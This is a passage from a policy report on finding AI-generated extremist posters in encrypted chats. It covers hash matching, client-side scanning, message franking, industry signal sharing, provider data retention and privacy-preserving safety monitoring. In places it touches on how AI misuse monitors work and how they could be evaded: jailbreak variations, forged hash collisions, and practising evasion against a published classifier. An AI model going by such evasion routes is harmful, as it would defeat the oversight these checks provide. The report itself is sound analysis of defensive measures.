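Apple's version of private matching hid the result from the phone. The phone attached an encrypted record to each photo, and Apple could open the records only once an account had passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. Staff would then look at reduced copies of the photos before reporting anyone. The threshold greatly reduces accidental errors. If an account has 20,000 photos, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, there is about a 2% chance of at least one false match but practically no chance of 30, unless many of the photos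 are near-identical shots of the same scene. This approach would be useless against a group in which a member shares one new poster a month.

By 18 August, people had found the hash function, NeuralHash, in a version of iPhone software already in use and worked out how it functioned. In *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, security expert Schneier (2021) reported early tests in which NeuralHash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. Someone had also produced a *collision*, two different pictures with the same hash. Schneier called the plan "a bad idea from the start". Apple shelved the plan in 2022 after the criticism.

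A collision between two arbitrary pictures would not by itself send an innocent person to prison, and Apple's threshold and human review were meant to catch such errors. The speed of the discovery is more worrying for anyone who wants to scan on phones. Someone will eventually reverse-engineer any code in an app used by hundreds of millions of people, so a design that depends on keeping the code secret will probably fail.

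### Why AI output strains the method

A hash list works best when people share the same file many times. An official Islamic State video or a well-known abuse image may circulate for years, and one entry on the list can match thousands of copies. AI removes much of the reason to reuse a file. If the member who made the lion poster asks for another, the new lion may face the other way under a different sky. The new poster's hash could then differ from the first in 100 of the 256 bits, so having the first poster on the list would not help find the second.

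If specialists need two days to find, confirm and list a new poster, a group that makes a new one every day would always have some in circulation that are not yet listed. The list would still be useful when a poster becomes popular and spreads unchanged to other groups, which is also when it does the most harm. Tech Against Terrorism feared that AI would turn one video into thousands of variants, but whether a list could match those variants also depends on how they were changed. Recompressed copies with slightly different colours might all match, while versions with new characters or settings would not.

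A watermark detector on the phone would avoid this problem, since it can recognise a new picture if the model that made it added the watermark. It would also check the picture before the messaging app shrank it. But a watermark is not evidence that a picture is harmful. If 5% of a billion pictures a day came from models that add the watermark, the detector would find about 50 million, nearly all of them harmless. It would make more sense to use the detector to label pictures for recipients, perhaps as "made with AI", than to report anyone.

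Putting the detector on phones would also let people test altered or forged pictures in private, as often as they liked. OpenAI's public image checker already allows some of this, but the company can limit how many files a user submits and watch for suspicious patterns. The risk would be greater for text, because the detectors described earlier need the provider's secret key. If the key leaked, the provider could switch to a new one but could no longer rely on the mark in text written with the old one.

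Checking signed metadata on a phone is safer because it requires only public keys. A messaging app could read a poster's C2PA manifest before shrinking the file and pass the label on to the recipient, but this would not work for a screenshot.

A provider could instead hash everything its model makes and let phones search a database of the hashes through private matching. The database would include new posters within seconds. However, it would cover all of the model's output, not just harmful material, and if a search returned the account behind each match, the provider would have a record of where its users' pictures travelled.

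### A billion pictures a day

Suppose a messaging service carries one billion images a day and its scanner wrongly flags one harmless image in a million. The service would get:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = about 1,000 false alerts a day

Whether this is tolerable depends partly on how much real material there is. If the scanner also found 100 real copies of listed posters that day, only one alert in 11 would be correct. The table covers higher error rates and assumes a reviewer spends one minute on each alert.

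| Share of harmless images wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | Reviewers needed, at eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | About 2 |
| One in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | About 2,100 |
| One in 50 | 20,000,000 | About 42,000 |

If the error rate for matching known images really is one in a million, the number of accidental errors is not in itself a strong objection, because a company can afford the two reviewers needed. Security researchers expect classifiers for new material to perform closer to the last row, and no company would employ 42,000 people to look at harmless photos. In an encrypted app, each false alert that reaches a reviewer also means that a stranger sees a private picture.

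A correct match is weaker evidence of wrongdoing for extremist propaganda than for child sexual abuse material. An abuse image is usually illegal whoever has it, but a match on the lion poster could come from a member recruiting with it, a journalist sending it to an editor, or a worried mother showing her sister what she found on her son's phone.

### The security researchers' case

By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists from 34 countries had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter to the EU's negotiators. Their first objection is that matching known images is less reliable than its supporters claim. They say attackers could create false matches, leading to false accusations against hundreds of thousands of people. They also say they know of no viable alternative to perceptual hashing.

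The signatories point to recent research on PhotoDNA. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel produced collisions for both PhotoDNA and NeuralHash without needing to know how the functions worked inside. (Leblanc-Albarel signed the letter and Preneel is its Belgian press contact, so the letter and the paper are not independent.) The finding weakens the argument that a company can prevent abuse of a hash function by keeping it secret. Reviewers could still clear most victims of a forged match, as Young and colleagues recommend, but a large number of forged matches could overwhelm them.

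The signatories currently see no prospect of error rates below a few percent in detecting new abuse images or *grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. If they are right, the earlier arithmetic nearly rules out scanning everyone's messages for either.

The signatories' other main argument is that scanning breaks the promise of end-to-end encryption even if the scanner never makes a mistake. They compare it to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes. Supporters answer that the encryption remains intact because the message still crosses the network in scrambled form. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) calls this technically true but compares scanning to someone reading a letter before it goes into the envelope. The disagreement is partly about what happens after a match. If the app only warns the user, nobody outside the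 chat learns anything and the promise holds. If the app sends a report, the promise fails for every picture it flags, including those it flags by mistake. *SoK* (Rahalkar and Virgaonkar, 2022), an earlier survey with the same short title as Scheffler and Mayer's, concluded that the moderation techniques then in use all violated the goals of end-to-end encryption to some extent.

The signatories also fear that governments would extend the list, for example to detect memes that criticise them. This concern applies to scanning for AI-made propaganda, which would itself extend the list. Somebody would have to decide whether the Carrot Khalifah belongs on it, and a government that dislikes a satirist could call the satirist's pictures extremist.

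### What child-protection bodies and governments reply

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, says that the tools exist and work. According to its *The petition no one would sign*, reports of child sexual abuse from EU services fell by 58% in 18 weeks after one large social media platform stopped looking for it in 2020. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations when an EU legal exemption allowing such searches was about to lapse in March 2026.

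The 58% figure is good evidence that companies find a lot of abuse when they look for it, and that reports from users don't make up the difference when companies stop looking. But it comes from a service that could read the content, so it doesn't show how well scanning would work on phones, where people can take the scanner apart or switch to an app without one. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that Spain's representative in the EU talks cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok. That example has the same limitation, because TikTok can search its public videos without scanning anyone's phone.

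Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that there may be no other automatic way to find abuse images in encrypted chats. The researchers' letter offers no technical alternative and supports scanning only suspects identified by a judicial authority, which would find fewer offenders but expose far fewer innocent people. *SEEK* (2026) describes a cryptographic version of the same compromise, in which investigators with legal authority could search encrypted messages for particular words without receiving the whole conversation. That could help with a suspect's chat about weapons, but investigators would first need a suspect, and a word search would not recognise a picture of a lion.

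### The EU's regulation and its temporary exemption

EU privacy law generally stops messaging companies from searching private messages, so companies that look for child abuse material rely on a temporary exemption. It expired on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament failed to extend it. A rarely used procedure brought it back in July (Stan, 2026, *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*). The renewed exemption lasts until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted communications, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection*. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan voluntarily.

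The permanent law, the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which critics call "Chat Control", is still under negotiation. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. The Parliament rejected this, and the member states did too after years of argument (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org).

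The negotiators still disagree mainly about who may be scanned and for what. The Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular users, for known material and with a judge's approval. At least nine member states want companies to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages.

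A leaked text then reopened that question. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that Ireland, which chairs the talks for the member states, had proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. The change would not require any company to scan this way, but it would remove a clear legal barrier for those that wanted to. The IWF has urged Ireland to reach a deal "without delay", according to O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

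The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators aim to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary exemption and its exclusion of encrypted messages stay in force until 2028. Either way, the regulation concerns child sexual abuse, so it would not give companies a new legal basis for scanning private messages for extremist posters.

### The UK's powers

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, said it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) describes the rules Ofcom finalised that day, which will require large platforms to search for child abuse material, including images not on any list of known material, but only in content users share publicly. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

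Section 121 of the Act could still lead to client-side scanning, because it lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find child abuse material in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for such software came into force only in September, and Ofcom has not announced that any tool meets them. Section 121 also covers terrorist content, but only where users share it publicly, so Ofcom could not use it to make Signal look for the lion poster in a closed group.

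Ofcom said it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect child abuse images, and it dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically. If the regulator doesn't trust software to recognise fraud, it seems unlikely to trust software to distinguish a lion used by extremists from one used by a football club.

For encrypted chats, Ofcom's guidance lets a platform judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom acknowledged that this may interfere significantly with users' privacy, since one bad picture could count against every member. WhatsApp already bans groups on this kind of evidence, but Signal doesn't have it. WhatsApp would also have little evidence against a group with an innocuous name and picture.

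## How reports from inside a closed group reach model providers

Anyone who has read the group's chat can pass the lion poster on, even if the chat is end-to-end encrypted. Cryptographers have also worked out how a messaging service can check that a reported message is genuine. The bigger gap is that messaging services and analysts who receive the poster have no routine way to report it to the company whose model made it.

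### Five ways out of the group

The simplest way to report something from inside a closed group is to press the report button in the app. According to the *Annual transparency report 2025* of the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual abuse, 46 of its members offered one in 2025, up from 36 a year earlier. The report goes to the messaging service, which can act against the group or the account that shared the poster.

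A member can also leak the chat by sending screenshots or an exported copy to a journalist or an analyst. A leak may cover months of conversation, but the recipient can't easily tell whether the leaker changed or left out messages.

An analyst can join the group and read posts as they arrive. The *TamTam* researchers refused to do this for reasons of safety and consent, and one person can follow only so many groups. Analysts pass on few specific items, even when those from public sources are included. GIFCT funds the network GNET, whose authors flagged 48 accounts or pieces of content to GIFCT's member companies in 2025, just under one a week, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

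A tip line run by the police or a charity is most useful to people outside the group, such as a mother who finds a poster made for the group on her son's phone. She may not know which app it came from, and may only be able to send a photo of the screen.

Finally, the police can seize a member's phone and read whatever is still on it. This may produce the fullest record, including the original files, but the police need a suspect first and may get the phone only after an attack. Unlike the others, they can also use a warrant to get account data from a model provider, as investigators did in the child abuse case described earlier.

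### Why committed members seldom report

Most people invited to the group presumably like the poster. A member who doesn't may still keep quiet, because reporting means admitting to having been in the group, and possessing some of the material may be a crime. In a group of 40, the others might also work out who made the report. Somebody who has lost interest can leave without reporting anything.

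These motives are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. When one large platform stopped searching for child sexual abuse, reports from users did not make up for the fall the IWF measured. But most people on that platform had probably never seen the abuse, so this can't show how often members of an extremist group report one another.

A small increase in members' willingness to report could make a report much more likely. If each of the other 39 members independently had a 1% chance of reporting a serious threat, the chance of at least one report would be about 32%. If each had a 5% chance, it would be about 86%. The real figures would be lower in a group whose members all think alike, but a service could still benefit from making it safer for the few who have doubts to report, for instance by accepting reports from people who have left the group.

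### How message franking works

A member could type a threat and claim that somebody else had sent it, so a service that can't read messages needs a way to check reports. *Message franking* is a cryptographic method that lets a recipient prove to a platform what an encrypted message said. Facebook introduced the first version. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, describe the usual approach, which would work like this for the poster's caption:

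1. The sender's app encrypts the caption and computes a *commitment*, a short code that fits only this text. The code reveals nothing about the text to anyone without a key, which the recipient's app obtains when it decrypts the message.
2. The platform sees the commitment but not the caption. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a tag, which it sends on with the message.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the caption and rejects it if it doesn't fit the commitment.
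4. If the recipient reports the caption, the app sends the platform the caption, its key, the commitment and the tag.
5. The platform checks that the tag is its own and that the caption fits the commitment.

The tag can be written as:

t = MAC(K, sender, time, c)

Here c is the commitment, K is the platform's secret key, and MAC (message authentication code) is a function whose result nobody can forge without K. A member who invents a message has no valid tag for it, and one who changes a word of a real message can't make it match c. The check in step 3 protects against a sender posting something that others can read but can't report, which a flaw in Facebook's first design allowed.

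Message franking helps the messaging service more than the model provider. The platform uses the same key to make and check the tags, so the provider would have to rely on the platform to confirm that a report is genuine. A valid tag also shows only who posted the caption, and that person may have copied it from another chat.

### Reporting a whole conversation

A report can mislead even if every message in it is genuine. Suppose one member asks, "Who are you playing on Saturday?" and another replies, "St Mark's. We'll slaughter them." Somebody who reports only the reply can make a football match look like a threat to a school. Messaging apps often include the surrounding messages in a report, but a modified app could leave some out without the platform noticing. Timestamps don't fully solve the problem, because two people can write at the same time, so the later message may not be an answer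 to the earlier one.

Namavari and Ristenpart's solution, *transcript franking*, has the platform count messages. In a two-person chat, it keeps two counters for each person, one for messages sent and one for messages received. Whenever someone sends or receives a message, the platform issues a tagged receipt with the current counts. If the receipts show that the person who replied had received five messages before replying, and the report contains only four of them, the moderator knows that one is missing but doesn't know its contents. The moderator can also see whether that person had received the question about Saturday before replying.

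In an earlier proposal by Chen and Fischlin, the apps supplied the order of messages. Namavari and Ristenpart showed that a malicious user could read an upsetting message, send a cruel answer, and attach false data indicating that they had not seen the first message. In Namavari and Ristenpart's design, the apps no longer supply the order, but the platform still relies on each app to confirm that a message has arrived.

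Transcript franking also lets people report their own messages, because the other person's app has confirmed receiving them. Without those messages, moderators would see only one side of the conversation, like the Brazilian police, who never received ChatGPT's replies.

In a group, the platform would need two counters for each member, or 80 for a group of 40, and each post would produce one sending receipt and up to 39 receiving ones. The counters would take up little space, but the platform's servers would have to keep them consistent. Users' apps could store them instead, though this would mean sending slightly more data and relying on honest users to report reused receipts. The design would probably suit WhatsApp better than Signal, since a platform has to know which messages belong to the same group to count them, and Signal has tried to avoid learning about its users' groups.

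### From the chat to the model provider

Suppose Discord or an analyst has the poster and suspects that a particular provider's model produced it. A useful report to the provider would include the original file if possible, the exact text, the date it first appeared, and enough of the group's conversation to explain why the material is extremist. If members had shared the prompt or a link to the chatbot conversation, as Neves found sovereign citizens doing, including it would make the report more useful. The report could leave out the names of people who only read the post.

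The provider would look for its own mark and then try to match the poster to an account, which carries the risk of false matches described earlier. Staff would then review the account's other requests. Without naming the user, the provider could tell the sender whether its model had made the poster and whether the company had taken action. Even a negative answer would help, because the analyst could move on to the next company. If the same account had made 30 other posters, the provider could send Discord their hashes.

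Child-safety organisations have standardised part of this process. A Tech Coalition working group that included leading AI companies wrote a template for reporting AI-generated abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house. The template covers the prompts, the outputs and any sharing of the images on other platforms. Forty-eight members of the Tech Coalition also have a way to get feedback on their reports from the police or hotlines.

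For extremist material, AI companies have much looser connections with the platforms and researchers who find it. Czerwinsky and Macdonald recommend regular channels between AI companies and social media platforms, and a structured way for researchers to pass on checked findings, especially about niche sites that are unlikely to join a formal scheme. They suggest adapting the Alan Turing Institute's repository of AI disinformation incidents for extremism. Until something similar exists, a group member's report will normally stop at the messaging service, and an analyst will have to find a contact at each AI company and hope for an answer.

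### What companies share about extremism

Companies already exchange some information. The table compares two GIFCT programmes with the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme and the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Lantern figures come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

| Programme | Who takes part | What they exchange | Results or status |
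|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT hash database | 23 listed companies and services, including Discord, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Hashes of terrorist images, videos and PDFs, with labels | About 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025 |
| GIFCT Signals Community of Practice | GIFCT members and applicants | Knowledge about detecting threats and sharing information | Set up in early 2026 |
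| Frontier Model Forum | Developers of leading AI models | Safety practices and other information | No specific focus on extremism |
| Lantern | 28 technology companies and three financial institutions | Links, hashes, keywords, AI prompts and account details | Action against at least 31,504 accounts in 2025 |

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Anthropic and TikTok were among seven that joined that year, while X, a founding member, left. A member that finds terrorist material can add a hash of it to the database if the material meets shared criteria. If another member's users upload a matching file, that member reviews it and decides what to do under its own rules.

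The database is best at finding known propaganda. About three-quarters of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour concern the glorification of terrorist acts, and only about 2% concern imminent threats. A new AI-generated poster would not match anything in it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Telegram and Signal are not among the 23 listed users. A company whose tool animates uploaded pictures could still use the database to recognise a known Islamic State image before turning it into a cartoon.

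GIFCT can also add hashes of attackers' own recordings soon after an attack. It opened the database to such material twice in 2025. GIFCT's *News* lists four activations between 22 September and 22 October 2026, for attacks in Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia. The procedure covers only material that attackers or their accomplices produce, so it would not cover an admirer's AI-generated remake.

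In 2025 a group of investigators from GIFCT member companies concluded that hashes were not enough, because extremists move between platforms. GIFCT therefore drafted a non-disclosure agreement that would let members share other kinds of signals, and expected to adopt it in 2026. The Signals Community of Practice continues this work, and its planned subjects include sharing links, analysing audio and mapping how users move between services. GIFCT's *Year Six Working Groups* describes it as being for teams from member companies and from platforms working towards membership, so an independent analyst would still have to go through one of those teams.

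Fraud provides another precedent. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* reports that OpenAI and 10 other companies have agreed to share intelligence on scams, including AI-generated media, through a Google system. Model providers are evidently willing to join such arrangements, at least for fraud.

### Lantern's results

Lantern is a better-tested example of what GIFCT wants to build. Participants shared 983,602 signals in 2025. About 58% were links and 38% were hashes, while only 6,941, or 0.7%, contained account information. Account signals can be very useful because they let another company look for the same person.

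In one case, police asked Meta for information about a man who was sharing abuse images. Meta investigated and shared what it found through Lantern. The payments company Block then identified 18 Cash App accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material, and Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. In another case, Meta shared a link to MEGA, a file-storage service. MEGA disabled the link, closed four accounts, found related accounts, and sent new signals back. An analyst who has the lion poster would want this kind of reply from a model provider.

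The published total of 31,504 accounts excludes action that the company sharing the signal had already taken, so it is a reasonable measure of what sharing added. It is also a minimum, because reporting results is voluntary. But it doesn't show how many signals led to no action or how many accounts companies closed by mistake.

Lantern has yet to show that sharing signals works well between messaging platforms and model providers. It received 5,641 signals about AI-related abuse in 2025, up from 327 in 2024, but social media companies supplied all of them. Most were links to apps that use AI to create fake nude pictures. The Tech Coalition planned to involve more companies that offer AI products in 2026.

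The programme already overlaps slightly with extremism. In August 2025 it added a label for "sadistic online exploitation", partly because child sexual abuse is common among violent extremist groups, and participants had used the label for 171 signals by the end of the year. The label could apply to a member of the 764 network who extorts a child. The lion poster would not qualify, because every Lantern signal must relate to child sexual exploitation.

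### Small firms and legal obstacles

The December 2025 report from GIFCT's AI working group helps explain why the same thing is hard to build for extremism and AI. Small AI firms often lack the resources to moderate content, and few start-ups take part in joint efforts. Early signs of misuse, such as a jailbreak, can look harmless to a company that doesn't monitor them over time. Legal and privacy constraints also limit what companies can share, although the report names no particular law as the main obstacle. Rules differ between countries, so extremists can choose services in the more permissive ones.

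GIFCT's *Membership* lists requirements for joining that include regular transparency reports, a public commitment to human rights and annual dues. The organisation helps applicants meet its criteria free of charge, but a three-person company with a popular image tool may still decide that other work is more urgent. An extremist can use that company's tool as easily as one from a large provider.

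In the near term, the working group planned a shared portal where members could look up trends and exchange threat indicators. It then wanted to map how campaigns move between platforms without revealing personal information, starting with pilots on propaganda and recruitment. The portal seems more achievable, because mapping a campaign across services means recognising the same people or material in several places, which is difficult without exchanging identifying details.

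### Copied errors, appeals and governments

If one company wrongly labels a satirical picture as terrorist propaganda, others may repeat the mistake. GIFCT and Lantern both say that a shared signal never triggers automatic action and that each company must decide for itself. This is a good safeguard for pictures, because a company with a match has its own copy to check. The safeguard is weaker for account details, which can include a name and date of birth, according to the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*. A company that receives these details may see nothing wrong on its own service and be tempted to rely on the first company's judgement.

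GIFCT's members also rarely comment on one another's hashes. Only about 2% had feedback at the end of 2025, and most of it was in agreement. A company that no longer has the original file can't check an old label, though it can remove the hash. Researchers at START, a US terrorism research centre, recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent, and GIFCT said in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* that it would implement them during 2025. Lantern's participants removed 44,210 signals that year, but some had reached the end of their retention period, so this is not a count of errors.

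Appeals are a harder problem. BSR warned that companies might penalise users without notice for something they did on another service, and that those users might have no effective way to complain. GIFCT requires its members to handle appeals, but a user who doesn't know that Discord sent the signal can't challenge it. Winning an appeal at one company doesn't correct the signal other companies have received unless the first company tells them.

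Lantern requires a company to find a violation of its own policies before acting against an account, which gives users some protection. A model provider that followed the same rule could not ban somebody just because Discord had. But the group member who asked only for a lion may have broken none of the provider's rules, so the provider might receive an accurate report about the poster and still have no grounds to act. I think the rule is worth keeping anyway, since the report would at least give staff a reason to look at the account's other requests.

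The last objection is that governments might demand the shared data. BSR pointed out that they could demand it from individual companies, which would leave the Tech Coalition with limited influence over the response. BSR's recommendations included blocking bulk downloads, limiting how long the database keeps personal data, outside audits, and access for trusted researchers. Lantern now has a data retention policy and yearly compliance reviews. Every participant completed a review in 2025 except one that had joined in late December.

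Governments can also influence what counts as terrorist material. GIFCT's database originally covered only groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. This made it hard for any one government to add its critics, but it left out the far right. The database now also includes material for the behaviour it shows, such as glorifying an attack. This covers more movements but leaves more to companies' judgement. Companies control GIFCT's Operating Board, while governments including Australia, Germany and the Netherlands have had seats on its advisory committee.

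## Privacy costs and legal limits of monitoring

How long a provider keeps conversations affects what misuse it can find later. It also affects users' privacy, because a government can demand only data that the company still has. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began offering businesses automated safety checks in which the provider's staff never read the chats. European law restricts much of the monitoring described so far, while US law leaves most of it to the companies.

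### What each method exposes

| Method | Whose data it examines | Do people read the content? | How long it lasts | Who learns the result | What a wrongly flagged person faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Every user of the model | Only some flagged chats | Days to years, depending on the provider | The provider | A blocked answer or a suspended account |
| Linking and grouping accounts (including Clio) | Many or all accounts | Usually not at first | As long as account records | The provider, sometimes other companies | A ban for what a housemate did |
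| Referral to police | The user and anyone named in the chat | Yes, reviewers and police | As long as police rules allow | The provider and the police | A police visit, perhaps arrest |
| Watermarks and signed metadata | Files that somebody checks | Not by the detector | As long as the mark survives | Whoever runs the check | A false claim that AI made their work |
| Tracing through stored outputs | Every user with stored outputs | Only likely matches | As long as the provider stores outputs | The provider, then perhaps the police | Suspicion for someone else's poster |
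| Client-side scanning | Everyone who uses the app | Only if the app sends a report | Depends on who receives the report | The user alone, or the company and police | A stranger sees a private picture |
| Reports from group members | One chat, including bystanders | Yes | Depends on who receives it | The messaging service, an analyst or the police | A ban based on part of a conversation |

Classifiers and phone scanning examine almost everybody, but usually no person sees the material. A report from a closed group exposes one chat, but a person may read all of it, including what harmless members wrote to one another. The number of people examined is therefore a poor measure of lost privacy on its own. Scoring a harmless prompt does the user very little harm if the program keeps no record, but a stored score could do a great deal of harm if it later reaches the police.

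### How long providers keep conversations

ChatGPT's consumer users largely control how long their chats are kept. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, chats stay in the account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then removes them within 30 days unless it has security or legal reasons to keep them. It may keep "temporary" chats, which never appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Files saved to the account's Library have to be deleted separately, so someone who deletes the chat that produced the lion poster may leave the poster behind.

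Anthropic removes deleted Claude chats within 30 days, but its *How long do you store my data?* lists longer periods for chats that its systems flag for breaking the rules. The company may keep the text of these chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same two- and seven-year limits for businesses, whose ordinary API requests it deletes within 30 days. Under its terms in 2025, Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default and those that human reviewers had read for up to three years.

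Under its rules, Anthropic keeps material longest when a classifier has flagged it. The request for a lion probably wouldn't be flagged, so it could disappear before anyone recognised the poster. If posters reached analysts at random times in the 120 days after members made them, and every member deleted the chat immediately, a 30-day limit would let the provider search for the chats behind only about a quarter of them. Scores kept for seven years can outlast the text they were based on, and then neither a reviewer nor the user can check whether they were right.

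Courts can override a provider's limits on how long it keeps chats. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* recounts that, in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including those users had erased. The order remained in force until September 2025. Customers with zero-retention agreements were unaffected because OpenAI had no copies of their requests.

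### What zero retention rules out

By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts, responses and classifier scores for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. Approved customers can choose *zero data retention*, which keeps the content out of abuse-monitoring logs and makes the customer responsible for its users' conduct. Even then, OpenAI retains for manual review any uploaded image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

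| Arrangement | What the provider can still do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats, kept until deletion | Review, group and search stored chats | Search most chats deleted over 30 days ago |
| API logs kept for 30 days | The same, for a month | Trace an unflagged poster found later |
| Zero retention | Score each request as it arrives | Read it later, search for it or compare it with earlier ones |
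| Zero retention with automated monitoring | Look for patterns in the customer's stored data | Have its own staff read the content or check it against a recovered poster |

If the lion poster came from a small image app with a zero-retention agreement, the model provider could not trace it. The app might be able to, but only if it kept its own records.

Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a blocked prompt. Anthropic expected the change to be unpopular, and many businesses declined to use the model Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, refused to let its private questions be logged for 30 days.

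OpenAI accepted the same argument about patterns but looked for a different solution. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a company's software weaknesses in one conversation and, in another, about what the company's security tools can detect (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)). OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, compares such conversations automatically. The data stays in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal.

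Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system's alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work until the system is ready for everyone. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives.

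These systems seem well suited to a bank that wants to know whether an employee or someone with a stolen password is misusing its account, but they would do less about the lion poster. The safeguards described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* target hacking, biological weapons and leaked credentials. They send flags to the customer, which is little use if the customer is the one misusing the model. Members of a closed group probably use consumer plans, which OpenAI's zero-retention terms don't cover.

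A promise that a company's staff can't read users' data is weaker than a promise that its systems can't. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that monitoring software has to unlock the data to scan it. When the comparison was published, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released an independent audit of its design, though OpenAI has since issued a technical white paper.

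### Private inference

Even with zero retention, the provider's computers handle each request in readable form while the model answers it. *Private inference* aims to close this gap by running requests in sealed hardware that the operator cannot read. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. WhatsApp followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which lets people use AI features such as message summaries without showing the messages to Meta. Both work roughly as follows:

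1. The company publishes a fingerprint of its server software in a log that it can't secretly rewrite.
2. Security hardware in the server measures the software that is actually running and signs the result, a step called *attestation*.
3. The user's device checks the signed result against the log. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only the sealed server can open it.
4. The server decrypts the request in protected memory, runs the model, encrypts the answer and erases its copies.

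Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple or Meta.

OpenAI began testing its Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) describes it as an early version without a published price. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), outsiders are supposed to be able to verify the hardware's security.

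Some safety checks still work in sealed hardware. The model can refuse a request, a classifier running beside it can block an answer, and the server can watermark a picture before releasing it. The server could also send out a small alert with one of eight categories and one of four severity levels. That gives 32 possible values, or five bits, which is far too little to reconstruct a prompt. But even one bit could reveal whether a user had mentioned a particular demonstration, so users need some way to know what the classifier looks for.

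Publishing the classifier would let outsiders check what it detects, but it would also let people practise evading it in private. If the company published only the classifier's fingerprint, outsiders could tell when it had changed but not what it now detected. A reasonable compromise might be to let independent auditors inspect the classifier and publish their findings.

The provider can't have a person read a suspicious request or search old outputs for the lion poster. Apple and WhatsApp also designed their systems to avoid linking requests to particular users, so the provider can't count one user's suspicious requests over a month. It also can't see part of a closed group's conversation when a member pastes in messages, as an ordinary chatbot's provider occasionally can.

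Sealed hardware can still fail. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from widely used secure processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which would stop most outsiders but not the company running the data centre.

### European law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with them only under a clear law, for a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which Russia had ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram argued that it could not do this for its secret chats without weakening encryption for everyone. The court held that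 requiring Telegram to weaken encryption for all users was disproportionate, which makes a general decryption duty hard to defend in any country bound by the Convention.

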